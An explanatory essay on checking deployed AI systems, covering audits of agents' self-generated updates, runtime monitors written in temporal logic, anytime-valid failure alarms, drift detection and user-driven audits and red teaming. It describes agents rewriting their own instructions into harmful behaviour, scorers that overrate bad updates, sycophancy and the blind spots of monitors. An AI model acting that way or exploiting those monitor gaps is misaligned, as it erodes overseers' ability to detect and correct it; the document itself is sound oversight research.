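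The researchers used this unexplained movement to estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. If random weekly changes have a standard deviation of 0.086, each week adds 0.086², or about 0.0074, to the variance of the total change. After five weeks, the variance is about 0.037. The small uncertainty left over from the last evaluation raises it to about 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.20. The largest change they observed around a release was the same size, so after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer rule out a change that large.

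I would not use five weeks as a rule for other systems, or even for this one. The uncertainty range is one to 21 weeks, and the agent seems to have moved in a few sudden steps, while the calculation assumes gradual drift. If the model also accounts for the late-May jump, the remaining data are consistent with no unexplained movement. An assessor can still use the method to calculate an interval from a system's history.

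Some outside evidence suggests that the improvement was real. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But Zhang and Esposito do not claim that evaluation caused the improvement, because every part of the service was being evaluated and there was nothing to compare it with. Their paper is also a preliminary study of one agent at one firm.

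### Updates that a system writes for itself

Some agents change without anyone releasing an update. They save memories, rewrite their own instructions or add new tools, and then behave differently. Some researchers call it "misevolution" when such changes lead to harmful behaviour.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, explains why an agent's own evidence for a change may be unreliable. The change may suit the agent's most recent tasks but make it worse at older ones. It may also raise the agent's scores by altering the style of its answers without improving its work. Lonkar does not measure how often these problems occur.

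His proposal is to let the agent suggest changes but adopt them only after a fresh audit:

1. The assessor freezes the proposed version, so that it cannot change during the audit.
2. The assessor tests it on new cases that played no part in producing it.
3. It must beat the current version by a set margin on at least one main objective.
4. It must not fall more than a set amount below a fixed reference version on any protected ability.
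5. It must pass every mandatory check, such as limits on which data it can use.
6. It then runs in a limited trial before it replaces the current version.

The fixed reference in step 4 prevents small losses from accumulating unnoticed. If each version could be one percentage point worse than the last, 20 updates could add up to a loss of 20 points. An old reference may eventually need replacing, so Lonkar requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one. The total permitted loss is then the sum of the declared allowances. For example, the total loss cannot exceed five points if the allowance is two points for the current version and one for each of three changes of reference.

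The audit also has to account for a scorer that rates the new version too highly. In Lonkar's method, the assessor takes a second fresh sample and scores it with both the usual scorer and a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people. The assessor estimates how much the usual scorer exaggerates the improvement, adds a margin for uncertainty and subtracts the total from the measured improvement.

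Lonkar tested this rule in a simulation. Each of the 3,000 runs had ten proposed updates, each with an even chance of being harmful. Harmful updates lowered performance by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scorer overrated updates by 0.25. A harmful update therefore seemed to improve performance by 0.15, well above the required 0.05. The audit accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 runs without the correction and in none with it.

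When the scorer overrated updates by only 0.10, the audit also worked without the correction, because a harmful update then seemed to make no difference. The correction failed in another test, where the scorer overrated updates by 0.25 but the second sample showed only 0.05, and the corrected audit accepted a harmful update in every run.

### Could anyone afford the audit?

The more updates an agent proposes, the more chances there are for a bad one to pass by luck. Lonkar keeps the total risk of a false acceptance below 5 per cent by giving each successive update a smaller share of that risk. The share is proportional to 1/*j*² for update number *j*, so the hundredth update gets one ten-thousandth of the first update's share. Later updates therefore need larger samples.

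For an audit with three tests, Lonkar gives sample sizes large enough to pass an update that clears the threshold by 0.10. Each test needs 84,564 observations for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would take more than four and a half years to produce the first sample. A simulator could produce it much faster, but the trusted procedure would have to score most of the cases, which would be expensive if the procedure relied on people. The sample sizes are cautious because they come from a worst-case formula, and Lonkar notes that other statistical methods might need less data.

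Smaller samples make the audit reject more good updates. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the simulated audit accepted 53 to 76 per cent of good updates, depending on how generous the scorer was.

Freezing the system is also awkward for a robot that learns from every errand. If each saved memory counts as an update, nobody could audit them all. The hospital might let the robot save memories but not use them until the next audit, though the hospital would then lose some of the benefit of the robot's learning.

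Lonkar has not tried the proposal on a real agent. Its guarantee covers only the abilities the assessor chose to measure, under conditions like those in the audit. A rare disaster may also barely change an average score, so he recommends separate limits for such events. The limited trial may catch some of what the audit missed, but going back to the previous version doesn't undo what the robot did during the trial. If it brought a patient the wrong drug, the patient may already have taken it.

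## How can requirements be checked while the system is running?

An audit covers only the version and conditions that the assessor tested. To check whether a robot still meets a requirement in daily use, a hospital can use a runtime monitor, a program that runs while the robot works. Some requirements, such as "stay at least two metres from people", apply at every moment, and a monitor can check these against sensor readings. Others limit how often something may go wrong, and checking them requires statistics.

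### From a sentence to a margin

Engineers write the two-metre rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. In signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, it becomes

G (distance ≥ 2)

where G stands for "globally" and means "at every moment". A run either meets this formula or breaks it. Engineers can also calculate the formula's robustness, which is how far the run was from the line between the two.

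Suppose the robot measures its distance from the nearest person four times and gets 3.5, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 metres. The margins over two metres are 1.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. The rule has to hold at every moment, so the robustness is the smallest margin, 0.2 metres. If the third reading had been 1.7 metres, the robustness would have been −0.3 metres, meaning the robot came 30 centimetres too close. In longer formulas, for example, "or" takes the larger of two values, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" reverses the sign.

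The robustness is also the margin for measurement error. If it is 0.2, the robot kept its distance at all four moments as long as no reading was more than 20 centimetres too high. It doesn't cover the time between readings, when somebody could have stepped closer and back again.

*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software library that turns such formulas into monitors. On a robot, the monitor receives the sensor messages, recalculates the robustness as readings arrive and publishes the result for other programs to use. Even the slowest version took only about half a millisecond per reading. Another program, rather than the monitor, could then slow the robot down when the robustness gets low and stop it when the robustness reaches zero. This arrangement, called runtime assurance, lets engineers use a component they cannot fully verify, provided that a monitor checks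 it and a safe fallback is ready.

Some rules refer to the future, such as "deliver within ten minutes of the order". RTAMT handles these by rewriting the formula to look back over the last ten minutes, so the result arrives when the ten minutes are up.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tried the library on a simulation of Toyota's Human Support Robot. One formula required the robot to stay more than 30 centimetres from people, obstacles and prohibited areas. Three more required the perception software to locate things accurately, the planner to find a clear path, and the controller to follow it. The researchers then sabotaged the planner, and the robot hit a desk. The robustness of the planner's formula fell below zero before that of the overall safety formula, which pointed to the planner as the cause.

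The researchers chose the fault in this demonstration, and the overall formula used exact positions from the simulator. On a ward, the monitor would depend on the robot's own sensors, and a person the sensors missed would not affect the robustness.

### Does the formula match the request?

A monitor enforces the formula, even if the nurse meant something different. For example, "Stay at least two metres from people" leaves unclear whether the rule covers the nurse who loads the tray, or what should happen when a visitor walks up to the robot. In a corridor two metres wide, a robot that followed the rule could never pass anyone.

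If the nurse would accept brief approaches, an engineer might write

G F<sub>[0,3]</sub> (distance ≥ 2)

which means that, from any moment, the distance must be at least two metres at some point in the next three seconds. Take a run with readings one second apart of 3.5, 2.6, 1.8, 2.4 and 2.9 metres. Under the original formula, its robustness is −0.2. Under the new one, the monitor finds the largest margin in the three seconds from each reading, then takes the smallest of these, which is 0.9. The same run breaks one formula and comfortably meets the other. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the tolerant pattern themselves for perception, because a short-lived error in locating an object rarely matters at once.

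A run can also satisfy a formula only because the situation it covers never arises. For example, the robot meets the rule "when a nurse calls, arrive within five minutes" all night if nobody calls. RTAMT supports an extension of the logic that separates inputs, such as the call, from outputs, such as the robot's arrival, and can identify such cases. Separating inputs from outputs also matters for the two-metre rule, because the robot does not control where people walk.

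The researchers wrote the formulas used in the RTAMT experiments themselves, so the experiments don't show that a nurse's own words would be translated into the right formula. In 2024, Srivastava and Fainekos called generating safety requirements from a user's intent a major open question. Some requests may have no adequate formula. Mirto and colleagues give "act helpfully" and "escalate appropriately" as examples of incomplete, context-dependent goals for AI agents.

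Users would still need to check the formulas produced by good translation software. If the software translated 95 per cent of requirements correctly and its errors were independent, a set of 20 requirements would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error. One way to catch such errors is to show the nurse a short run, such as the one above, that satisfies one possible formula but not another, and ask whether the robot behaved acceptably. This works like a distinguishing query, but it tests what the user wants instead of what the robot can do.

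### Why not run a significance test every day?

Suppose the ward tolerates a failure rate of 5 per cent. Staff could run an ordinary significance test each evening and sound an alarm if a robot with that failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing at least as many failures as they saw that day. As with the weekly check on a chatbot, false alarms would add up. If each test uses only that day's deliveries, the chance of at least one false alarm in 60 days is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

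Testing all the deliveries so far each evening makes false alarms less frequent but does not solve the problem. The gap between the observed and tolerated rates, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as deliveries accumulate. An ordinary test raises the alarm when this gap passes a fixed threshold, and over enough evenings chance alone will push it past that threshold. The 5 per cent risk of a false alarm applies only to a single test whose timing was chosen in advance.

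### A score that staff can check at any time

Statisticians call a test "anytime-valid" if its limit on false alarms holds however often people look at the results. One way to build such a test is to bet on failures at fair odds. If failures have a 5 per cent chance, the fair odds are 19 to 1. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and stakes a tenth of its current score on each delivery:

- If the delivery succeeds, the monitor loses the stake and multiplies the score by 0.9.
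- If the delivery fails, the monitor wins 19 times the stake and multiplies the score by 2.9.
- If the score reaches 20, the alarm sounds.

When the true failure rate is exactly 5 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1

so the score does not grow on average. At lower failure rates, its average shrinks.

To see why this limits false alarms, imagine 1,000 hospitals that each start with a score of 1 and stop if they reach 20. Together they start with 1,000 points, and on average, fair bets do not increase the total. Fifty hospitals with 20 points each would account for all 1,000 points, so on average no more than 50 hospitals can ever reach 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, even if staff check the score after every delivery for years. More generally, the chance of ever reaching a threshold *c* is at most 1/*c*, a result called Ville's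 inequality.

If the true failure rate is 15 per cent, the score tends to grow. Its logarithm rises by an average of

0.15 × ln 2.9 + 0.85 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.070

per delivery, and it has to rise by ln 20, or about 3.0. The alarm therefore sounds after roughly 43 deliveries, which is less than a day's work for a robot that makes 50. Individual waits vary a lot. Three failures in a row at the start would be enough, because 2.9³ is 24.4.

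The test is much worse at detecting failure rates only slightly over the limit. With this stake, the logarithm of the score rises on average only when the failure rate is above about 9 per cent. At 8 per cent it falls on average, so the alarm may never sound even though the rate is over the limit. A smaller stake, with multipliers of 1.6 and 0.968, would detect a rate of 8 per cent after roughly 370 deliveries. The ward can run both bets and use the average of their scores, because an average of fair bets is also fair.

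A good record also delays the alarm. Five failures in the first 100 deliveries would leave the score at about 0.009. If the failure rate then rose to 15 per cent, the alarm would take about 110 more deliveries instead of 43. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an older technique, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the scores the monitor would have if it had started at each earlier point. This weakens the guarantee. False alarms will happen eventually, but only after an average of at least *c* observations. With *c* set to 20,000, as in the paper's experiments, a robot making 50 deliveries a day would run for an average of at least 400 days before a false alarm.

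The 5 per cent limit also assumes that each delivery has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing, given everything that happened before. If a broken lift ruins ten deliveries in a row, the alarm will sound even if the rate for the whole year is acceptable, though staff would probably want to know about the lift anyway.

### Has the system changed, or has it got worse?

Many monitors look for any change in the data, including harmless ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, argues that a monitor should warn only of harmful changes. Their method tracks a measure of error and warns only when a cautious lower estimate of the average error in use exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the original error by more than a set tolerance.

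WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, instead compares the error on each new case with the errors on a set of reference cases. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. WATCH bets against this and keeps a running score of the results. For example, a bet on large errors multiplies the score by 1.4 when only 10 per cent of the reference errors are larger than the new one, and by 0.6 when 90 per cent are.

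On its own, this would also raise an alarm for harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis in a hospital whose patients become younger. Young adults were common in the training data and their risk is easier to predict, so no alarm is needed. To account for this, WATCH gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the current patients. If patients under 30 become twice as common, reference cases from that age group count double.

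WATCH also runs a second monitor that looks only at the inputs, such as patients' ages. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

| Monitor of inputs | Main monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The patients have changed, but the model can cope |
| Alarm | Alarm | The patients have changed too much for reweighting to help |
| No alarm | Alarm | The same kind of patient now has different outcomes, perhaps because of a new infection |

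One experiment used data on medical spending and changed the mix of people after 500 cases. The model gave a range for each person meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. After the change, the unweighted method's ranges contained the true value more often than before, yet that method still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. In a test on photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when changes in brightness were slight but did when they became severe.

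The researchers also measured how many cases passed between a harmful change and the alarm. They compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, setting the limit on false alarms at 1 per cent for both.

| Data | WATCH | Direct tracking of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

The unweighted version was about as fast as WATCH, so weighting helps by reducing needless alarms rather than by raising alarms sooner. WATCH's advantage over direct tracking also depends on the guarantee used. Under the weaker guarantee, which is based on the average wait for a false alarm, direct tracking took 154 cases on the bicycle data and WATCH took 156.

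The two methods also detect different things. WATCH detects that the pattern of errors no longer fits the reference cases. Because it can bet on small errors as well as large ones, it could in principle raise an alarm when predictions have improved. Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm is slower in most of these tests but is direct evidence that errors have increased. A hospital could use WATCH as an early warning and then count failures to find out whether patients are worse off.

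Weighting cannot help with tasks missing from the reference cases. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by data scientists from universities and companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the example of a coding agent. A two-week trial might cover routine debugging, but after release people might use the agent to move programs from one system to another. Debugging data cannot show how well the agent does this, however much is collected.

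Prinster and colleagues have also corrected their theory. Early versions of the paper left out the condition that new data may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The researchers found the gap while reviewing the paper with the help of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. They say the experiments are unaffected, but the corrected guarantee does not cover systems whose new cases depend on the order of earlier ones.

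### Monitoring with few correct answers

All these error tests need labels, meaning the correct answer for each case. For the robot, somebody has to confirm that the right drug reached the right patient. Nurses may have time to check only a few deliveries a day. If they check in batches at the end of the week, an alarm based on those checks cannot sound until then.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many from another AI model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the failure rate is

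(model's rate on unchecked cases) + (true rate on checked cases − model's rate on checked cases)

Suppose the model classifies recordings of 1,000 deliveries and marks 6 per cent as failures. Nurses check another 100 deliveries and mark 8 per cent as failures, while the model marks 5 per cent of the same 100. The model's rate is 3 percentage points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 6 + 3, or 9 per cent. The correction works on average even if the model is poor, but a better model makes the estimate more precise. The monitor then applies an anytime-valid limit to this estimate.

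The researchers tested the method with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In the first test, they added increasing noise to photographs, and the average error crossed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

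In the second test, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. The average error since the start crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm sounded at about step 500 when a model supplied extra labels, compared with step 530 with true labels alone. With adaptive weighting, which adjusts how much the estimate relies on the model's labels, the alarm sounded on average at step 450 when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied them and at step 509 when a much smaller model did.

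The extra labels therefore helped modestly. In the second test, the alarm came 220 steps after the crossing, or 3,520 questions at 16 per step. A robot making 50 deliveries a day would need about 70 days to produce as many cases. The delay would be different on a ward, but a statistical guarantee does not ensure a quick warning. These experiments also allowed a total false-alarm risk of up to 25 per cent in most cases, and an alarm with a stricter limit would take longer.

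The method needs at least one true label at every step, and the labelled cases must represent the rest. If nurses check only the deliveries that look suspicious, the failure rate among them will be unusually high, so the correction will be wrong. A hospital should choose the deliveries to check at random and record the suspicious ones separately.

### Can a monitor identify the source of the risk?

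A robot's failure alarm does not show whether its map, its camera or its latest model caused the problem. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that estimates the risk from three sources: data, hardware, and models or algorithms. The monitor repeatedly predicts what the AI system will do next, measures how surprising the actual behaviour was, infers which source could explain it, and updates its own model. It can then change which data, hardware or models the AI system uses.

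Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the monitor assigned to the event. An event with a predicted probability of 50 per cent has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 per cent has a surprise of 4.6. A surprising event can be harmless. For instance, the robot might take an unusual route because a nurse asked it to avoid a sleeping patient.

Finding the source of a surprise is harder than noticing it. If a robot keeps going to the wrong room, the cause could be an outdated map, a damaged camera or a bad update. Banerjee and Raju prove that, under simplified conditions, the chance of blaming the wrong source is at most 7 × exp(−*s*²/8), where *s* is the size of the change relative to the noise. This bound falls below 5 per cent when *s* is above about 6.3. The proof also assumes that only one source has changed and that each source affects the system's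 behaviour in a distinct way. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the effects of data, hardware and models may be impossible to tell apart in practice.

Another of their theorems puts an upper limit on the true risk by adding the probability that the monitor's risk rating exceeds its limit to the probability that the rating looks acceptable when the true risk is too high. The hospital would have to measure the second probability, which again requires evidence of actual harm. CENTRY is supported by such theorems and an illustrative example, so it is better regarded as a design that still needs testing before use on a ward.

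### Rare failures and private records

A failure rate treats all failures alike, so a wrong drug counts the same as late linen. The ward could set a separate limit for wrong drugs, perhaps one in 10,000 deliveries. If the true rate were ten times higher, the robot would still make an average of 1,000 deliveries, or 20 days' worth, before the first error, and a count of failures cannot give a warning before then. A rule that blocks the action, such as the locked drug drawer described earlier, is more useful for severe failures, and a single severe failure should be enough to start an investigation. Chou and colleagues note that rare but damaging failures can be reason enough not to launch a product, even if its average quality has improved.

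Margins can give an earlier warning. If the robot's closest approach to people shrinks from 2.6 to 2.2 metres over a month, staff have a reason to investigate, even though the robot has not broken the two-metre rule. This works only for dangers that somebody has expressed as a measurable quantity.

Monitoring also creates records about patients and staff. The two-metre rule requires little information because RTAMT works with times and numbers. A hospital could keep the distances and delete the camera images, though staff may need the images to work out why an alarm sounded. Checking whether a patient received the right drug requires much more information. If the hospital used an outside company's language model to label deliveries, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 for exam-style questions, it might have to send that company a record of every delivery, including those no nurse checked.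 The hospital could avoid this by running a model on its own computers, though a smaller model might delay the alarm.

### What should follow an alarm?

When a hospital robot is about to break a safety rule, software has to respond at once. The obvious fallback is to stop the robot, but a robot that stops in a doorway may block a trolley carrying an emergency patient, and the medicine it was delivering will be late. The hospital therefore has to assess the fallback too, and decide who will deliver the medicine when the robot cannot.

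Staff have more time to respond to an alarm about the failure rate. They should first check whether the robot itself has changed, since a new reviewer or a faulty sensor can also raise the recorded rate. Meanwhile, they can restrict the robot to low-risk errands such as carrying linen. If the failures are real and began with an update, the hospital can retest the abilities most likely to have changed.

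The hospital could compare a possible replacement with the current software using what Chou and colleagues call shadow evaluation. Both versions receive the same live requests, but only the current version's answers reach users. On a ward, the new planner could propose a route for every errand while the robot followed the old one's routes. Staff could compare the routes without risk to patients, but would not see how people in the corridor respond to the new ones.

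Monitoring more requirements also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a ward monitors ten requirements, each with a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent when the alarms are independent. Raising each threshold from 20 to 200 brings the total risk back to 5 per cent at most, but detecting a failure rate of 15 per cent would then take about 76 deliveries instead of 43.

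## What can users find that professional testers miss?

A runtime monitor checks only the requirements that somebody has written down. A nurse may notice that a hospital robot's warning beep sounds like the alarm on an infusion pump, and that her colleagues have started to ignore both. No written requirement forbids the similarity, and a tester in a laboratory without infusion pumps would have no reason to look for it.

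People often find faults in software while using it. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named this practice, which includes any case in which people detect, investigate or try to understand harmful machine behaviour through their ordinary use of a system. Like the methods described earlier, these audits consist of queries, but users choose the queries themselves and often begin by accident.

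### Why do users notice different failures?

Testers look for problems they can imagine. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial biases from image-captioning software. After release, users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The team hadn't thought to look for this fault, though a single photograph of a mosque might have revealed it.

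Some harms are easier to recognise for the people they affect. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated pictures of disabled people and noticed that the pictures tended to show wheelchair users who looked sad, lonely and inactive. Any one of these pictures might seem harmless to a tester who did not know the stereotype.

Users also do things that designers did not plan for. On a ward, a visitor's child might try to ride on the delivery robot. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, where people talked to it in ways its developers had not foreseen. Within 24 hours, it was producing racist and misogynistic messages and Microsoft had to shut it down.

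Users' findings should still add to the maker's tests, not replace them, because no single group can see everything (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026).

### From one odd picture to a public test

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter made previews of large pictures by cropping them to the part a neural network predicted people would want to look at. The preview showed only the user, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again, and the preview still left his colleague out.

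Thousands of people joined the discussion, and many ran their own tests. One test put the US politicians Mitch McConnell, who is white, and Barack Obama, who is Black, at opposite ends of a long picture. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the algorithm might prefer McConnell's red tie to Obama's blue one, so another test swapped the ties and changed nothing else. Like a distinguishing query, this separated two explanations. The preview still showed McConnell.

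Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it. After the users' tests, the company promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give people more control over their previews.

Shen and colleagues divide such audits into four stages: people notice a problem, tell others about it, test possible explanations and try to get the problem fixed. They collected 15 cases and studied four in depth.

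| Case | What users noticed | Evidence | Publicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Previews left out people with darker skin | Many shared tests | Wide | Twitter promised changes |
| Twitter, 2019 | A preview cut off two women's heads but neither man's | Very few tests | Little | No change at the time |
| Yelp, from 2011 | Good reviews disappeared after businesses refused to buy advertising | Bias never proved | Wide | Almost 700 lawsuits, none successful |
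| Booking.com | The worst possible ratings gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10 | Users' tests and a formal study | Little | The site later lowered the minimum to 1 |

The Yelp owners attracted much more attention than the Booking.com users, even though the Booking.com users were right and the owners never proved their case. Shen and colleagues suggest that the owners had more at stake, since a rise of half a star made restaurants 30 to 49 per cent more likely to fill their seats. The owners could also discuss the problem on Yelp's forums. Booking.com's customers had no way to talk to each other on the site, so they put their warnings in hotel reviews.

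The 15 cases that Shen and colleagues collected can't show how often users find real faults. The team started with well-known examples and searched the news and social media for more, so it probably missed audits that attracted no attention. Nine of the cases also began with researchers or people who worked in technology, who aren't typical users.

### One bad result or a pattern?

One example is enough to establish some failures. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas, nobody had to show that this happened often, because it should never happen. Other complaints require a comparison. A researcher who searched for her own name on Google saw advertisements that linked it with an arrest record. To find out whether the advertisements discriminated, she had to search for many names common among Black people and compare the results with those for other names.

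Public tests can mislead because people tend to share striking results. Suppose 1,000 people each try five pairs of photographs on a cropping algorithm that is equally likely to favour either face. About 31 of them (1,000 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>) will see it favour the lighter-skinned person all five times. If only those 31 post their results, readers will see what looks like convincing evidence of a bias that does not exist. Users can avoid this by agreeing on the photographs beforehand and reporting every result.

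### Tools that help users look

Unlike the volunteers who read descriptions of the Zelda-like game, an auditor has to decide what to test. Several research groups have built software to help with this. *MonitrLLM* (2026) credits Lam and colleagues with showing in 2022 that people without technical training can lead an investigation of a whole system. Such auditors need help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and presenting their findings. Lam and colleagues built their tool, IndieLabel, to audit software that classifies the sentiment of text.

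Deng and colleagues built WeAudit for systems that generate pictures from written prompts. They first watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 test such a system. Almost none drew on their own lives until the researchers told them to. Participants also struggled to explain what was wrong with a picture, even when they sensed a problem.

WeAudit shows users the pictures from two prompts side by side, offers examples of earlier findings and lists topics that few people have explored. Users can file reports, discuss them and check each other's work. In the main study, 45 university students spent 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and filed 164 reports.

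Participants spent 83 per cent of their time on the comparison page, and about three-quarters of the reports compared prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

Participants who viewed more examples filed more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but these were often close variations on what they had just read. The correlation doesn't show that the examples helped, because keen participants may have read more examples and found more problems anyway.

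Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living reviewed the results and found the reports useful. However, the reports came from outside their own work, so the study can't show whether such reports lead to repairs. It also had no comparison group using an ordinary interface, so it's unclear how much of the students' success was due to WeAudit.

Newer tools automate some of the user's work. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which AI agents suggest prompts, point out possible failures and draft the report. Another agent combines the findings for the developers. This may save time, but users might look only where the agents point. Deng and colleagues left AI features out of WeAudit because earlier studies had found risks in using generative AI for auditing.

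*MonitrLLM* describes a system that collects people's ordinary conversations with chatbots, along with what each person wanted and whether they got it. A community can then study its own successes and failures without having to invent tests, because people are using the chatbot for their own purposes.

### Public contests and red teaming

Companies have also invited the public to look for faults. In 2021, Twitter ran a "bias bounty" for finding harmful biases in its cropping algorithm. OpenAI held a contest for feedback on bad ChatGPT answers. Other companies have used red-teaming events, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One venue was the Red Team village at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

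*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that user-driven audits can be a new kind of third-party audit, but that a system's maker can also run them. An audit is not independent if a company chooses the rules and decides what to publish, even if the participants are outsiders.

The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a US workshop at which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI discussed public red teaming. She said it takes fewer resources than red teaming by specialists, but is effective only if organisers make the purpose clear, decide beforehand what useful data would look like and define their terms. For example, a hospital that invited staff to trick its robot into a wrong delivery would first have to say whether a delivery to the right room but the wrong bed counts as wrong.

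Prizes can encourage people to explore neglected subjects, and one of the professionals in the WeAudit study suggested bonuses for doing so. Shen and colleagues warn that payment could also weaken the motives that lead people to report problems without pay.

### Panels that work on realistic tasks

Contests attract people who want to break AI systems, but a hospital also needs to know what happens when people use these systems to do their jobs. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose to study such everyday use through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University.

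Under one plan, thousands of people would work remotely on realistic tasks using commercial AI systems. They would report what happened, including when they corrected an answer, ignored it or gave up. A scripted program would give the same tasks to the same systems. People and a language model would then each classify both sets of results, using the same criteria.

Comparing results from scripted tests and real use could show where a system does well in the tests but badly in practice. Suppose a chatbot for drug information gives an acceptable answer in 95 of 100 scripted tasks, but nurses get what they need from it only 70 times in 100. The nurses may be phrasing their questions differently, or spending so long checking answers that they give up. Their reports could help explain the gap.

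The white paper describes a design but gives no trial results. It also defers the exact formulas for FRAME's measures. Organisations would pay to sponsor trials, although Schwartz and Waters say sponsors would not control the methods or what FRAME publishes.

Participants could use the systems as they normally would, but FRAME and its sponsors would choose the tasks. The panels could therefore reveal unexpected ways of doing a known job more easily than they could reveal jobs that nobody had thought of. For privacy, FRAME would also recreate workplaces instead of collecting data from real ones, so a panel of nurses at home, for example, would not hear a robot's beep next to an infusion pump.

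### Who reports, and who stays silent?

Critics often object that user reports come from an unrepresentative few. In the WeAudit study, which had 45 student participants, race and gender made up 69 per cent of the tags for affected groups. Nobody filed a report about education and disability together, even though WeAudit pointed users to neglected topics. A more varied group might have reported on different topics.

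People who have given up on a system also tend to stop giving feedback on it. Chou and colleagues note that users put off by an early bad experience may not come back, even after the system improves. Nurses who have gone back to carrying trays themselves will not report the robot's latest mistakes. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told the National Academies workshop that a popular product may have the opposite problem, receiving so much feedback that its maker overlooks unusual problems.

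Users can find a fault without being representative, since one confirmed wrong delivery shows that a hospital delivery robot can make one. But reports from unrepresentative users aren't enough to estimate how often the fault happens. If the night shift files 20 reports and the day shift files two, the robot may be worse at night, or one night nurse may be more diligent about reporting. The hospital would have to check a random sample of deliveries from each shift to find out.

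### What can't users see?

A technology entrepreneur found that the credit limit on his Apple Card was 20 times higher than his wife's, although she had a better credit score and they filed joint tax returns. He could see the difference because he knew both limits, while someone who lived alone would have had no other limit to compare with their own.

Hospital staff can have the same difficulty. If the robot regularly serves one ward before another, nurses on the second ward will see that their deliveries are late but not why. They might discover the pattern by comparing delivery times with the first ward.

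Sharing will not reveal everything. If the robot sends camera images to its maker, patients and nurses may not be able to tell, so someone with access to the software or its network traffic has to check.

### Satisfied users can be wrong

Users can only complain about errors they notice. Suppose a hospital chatbot gives 1,000 answers a week, of which 100 are wrong. Staff notice half of the errors and make 50 complaints. After an update, 120 answers are wrong, but the chatbot sounds more confident and staff notice only a quarter of the errors, so they make 30 complaints. Complaints have fallen by 40 per cent even though errors have risen by 20 per cent.

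Training the next version to reduce complaints could make the problem worse, because a more persuasive wrong answer would score better than a hesitant one. Approval ratings are therefore a poor substitute for checks against correct answers. Some professionals in the WeAudit study wanted reports like the students' because those reports explained what was wrong, which a preference between two answers does not do.

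Some harms may even go together with high satisfaction. For example, a person who can't stop using a chatbot may well rate it highly. At the National Academies workshop, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind cited the addictive properties of chatbots as an example of something important but hard to measure, and suggested laboratory studies, surveys and interviews. Sycophancy, a system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, may be another such harm, and FRAME's plans include tracking how it builds up for different users.

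### Who does the work, and who is responsible?

The WeAudit students spent 30 hours in total on their 164 reports, or about 11 minutes per report. That excludes the time they later spent on discussion and the work of 84 people the researchers recruited online to check the reports. If 30 nurses on a ward each filed one such report a week, the reports would take five and a half hours of nursing time each week.

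It is hard to decide how to pay users for testing. They tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report, and some who filed few reports made especially valuable ones, so paying by the report would ignore most of the work. One of the professionals pointed out that hourly pay could reward people who only pretended to test.

Deng and colleagues recommend that companies pay users fairly and protect them from distressing material. They also suggest dividing audits into small tasks that people can choose between. Some participants might welcome the choice, because seven of the nine most active commenters filed only one or two reports, and several said they preferred discussion to testing. Users can also benefit from taking part. Of the 17 students who answered a survey four months later, 15 said the session had changed their awareness of how AI can cause harm.

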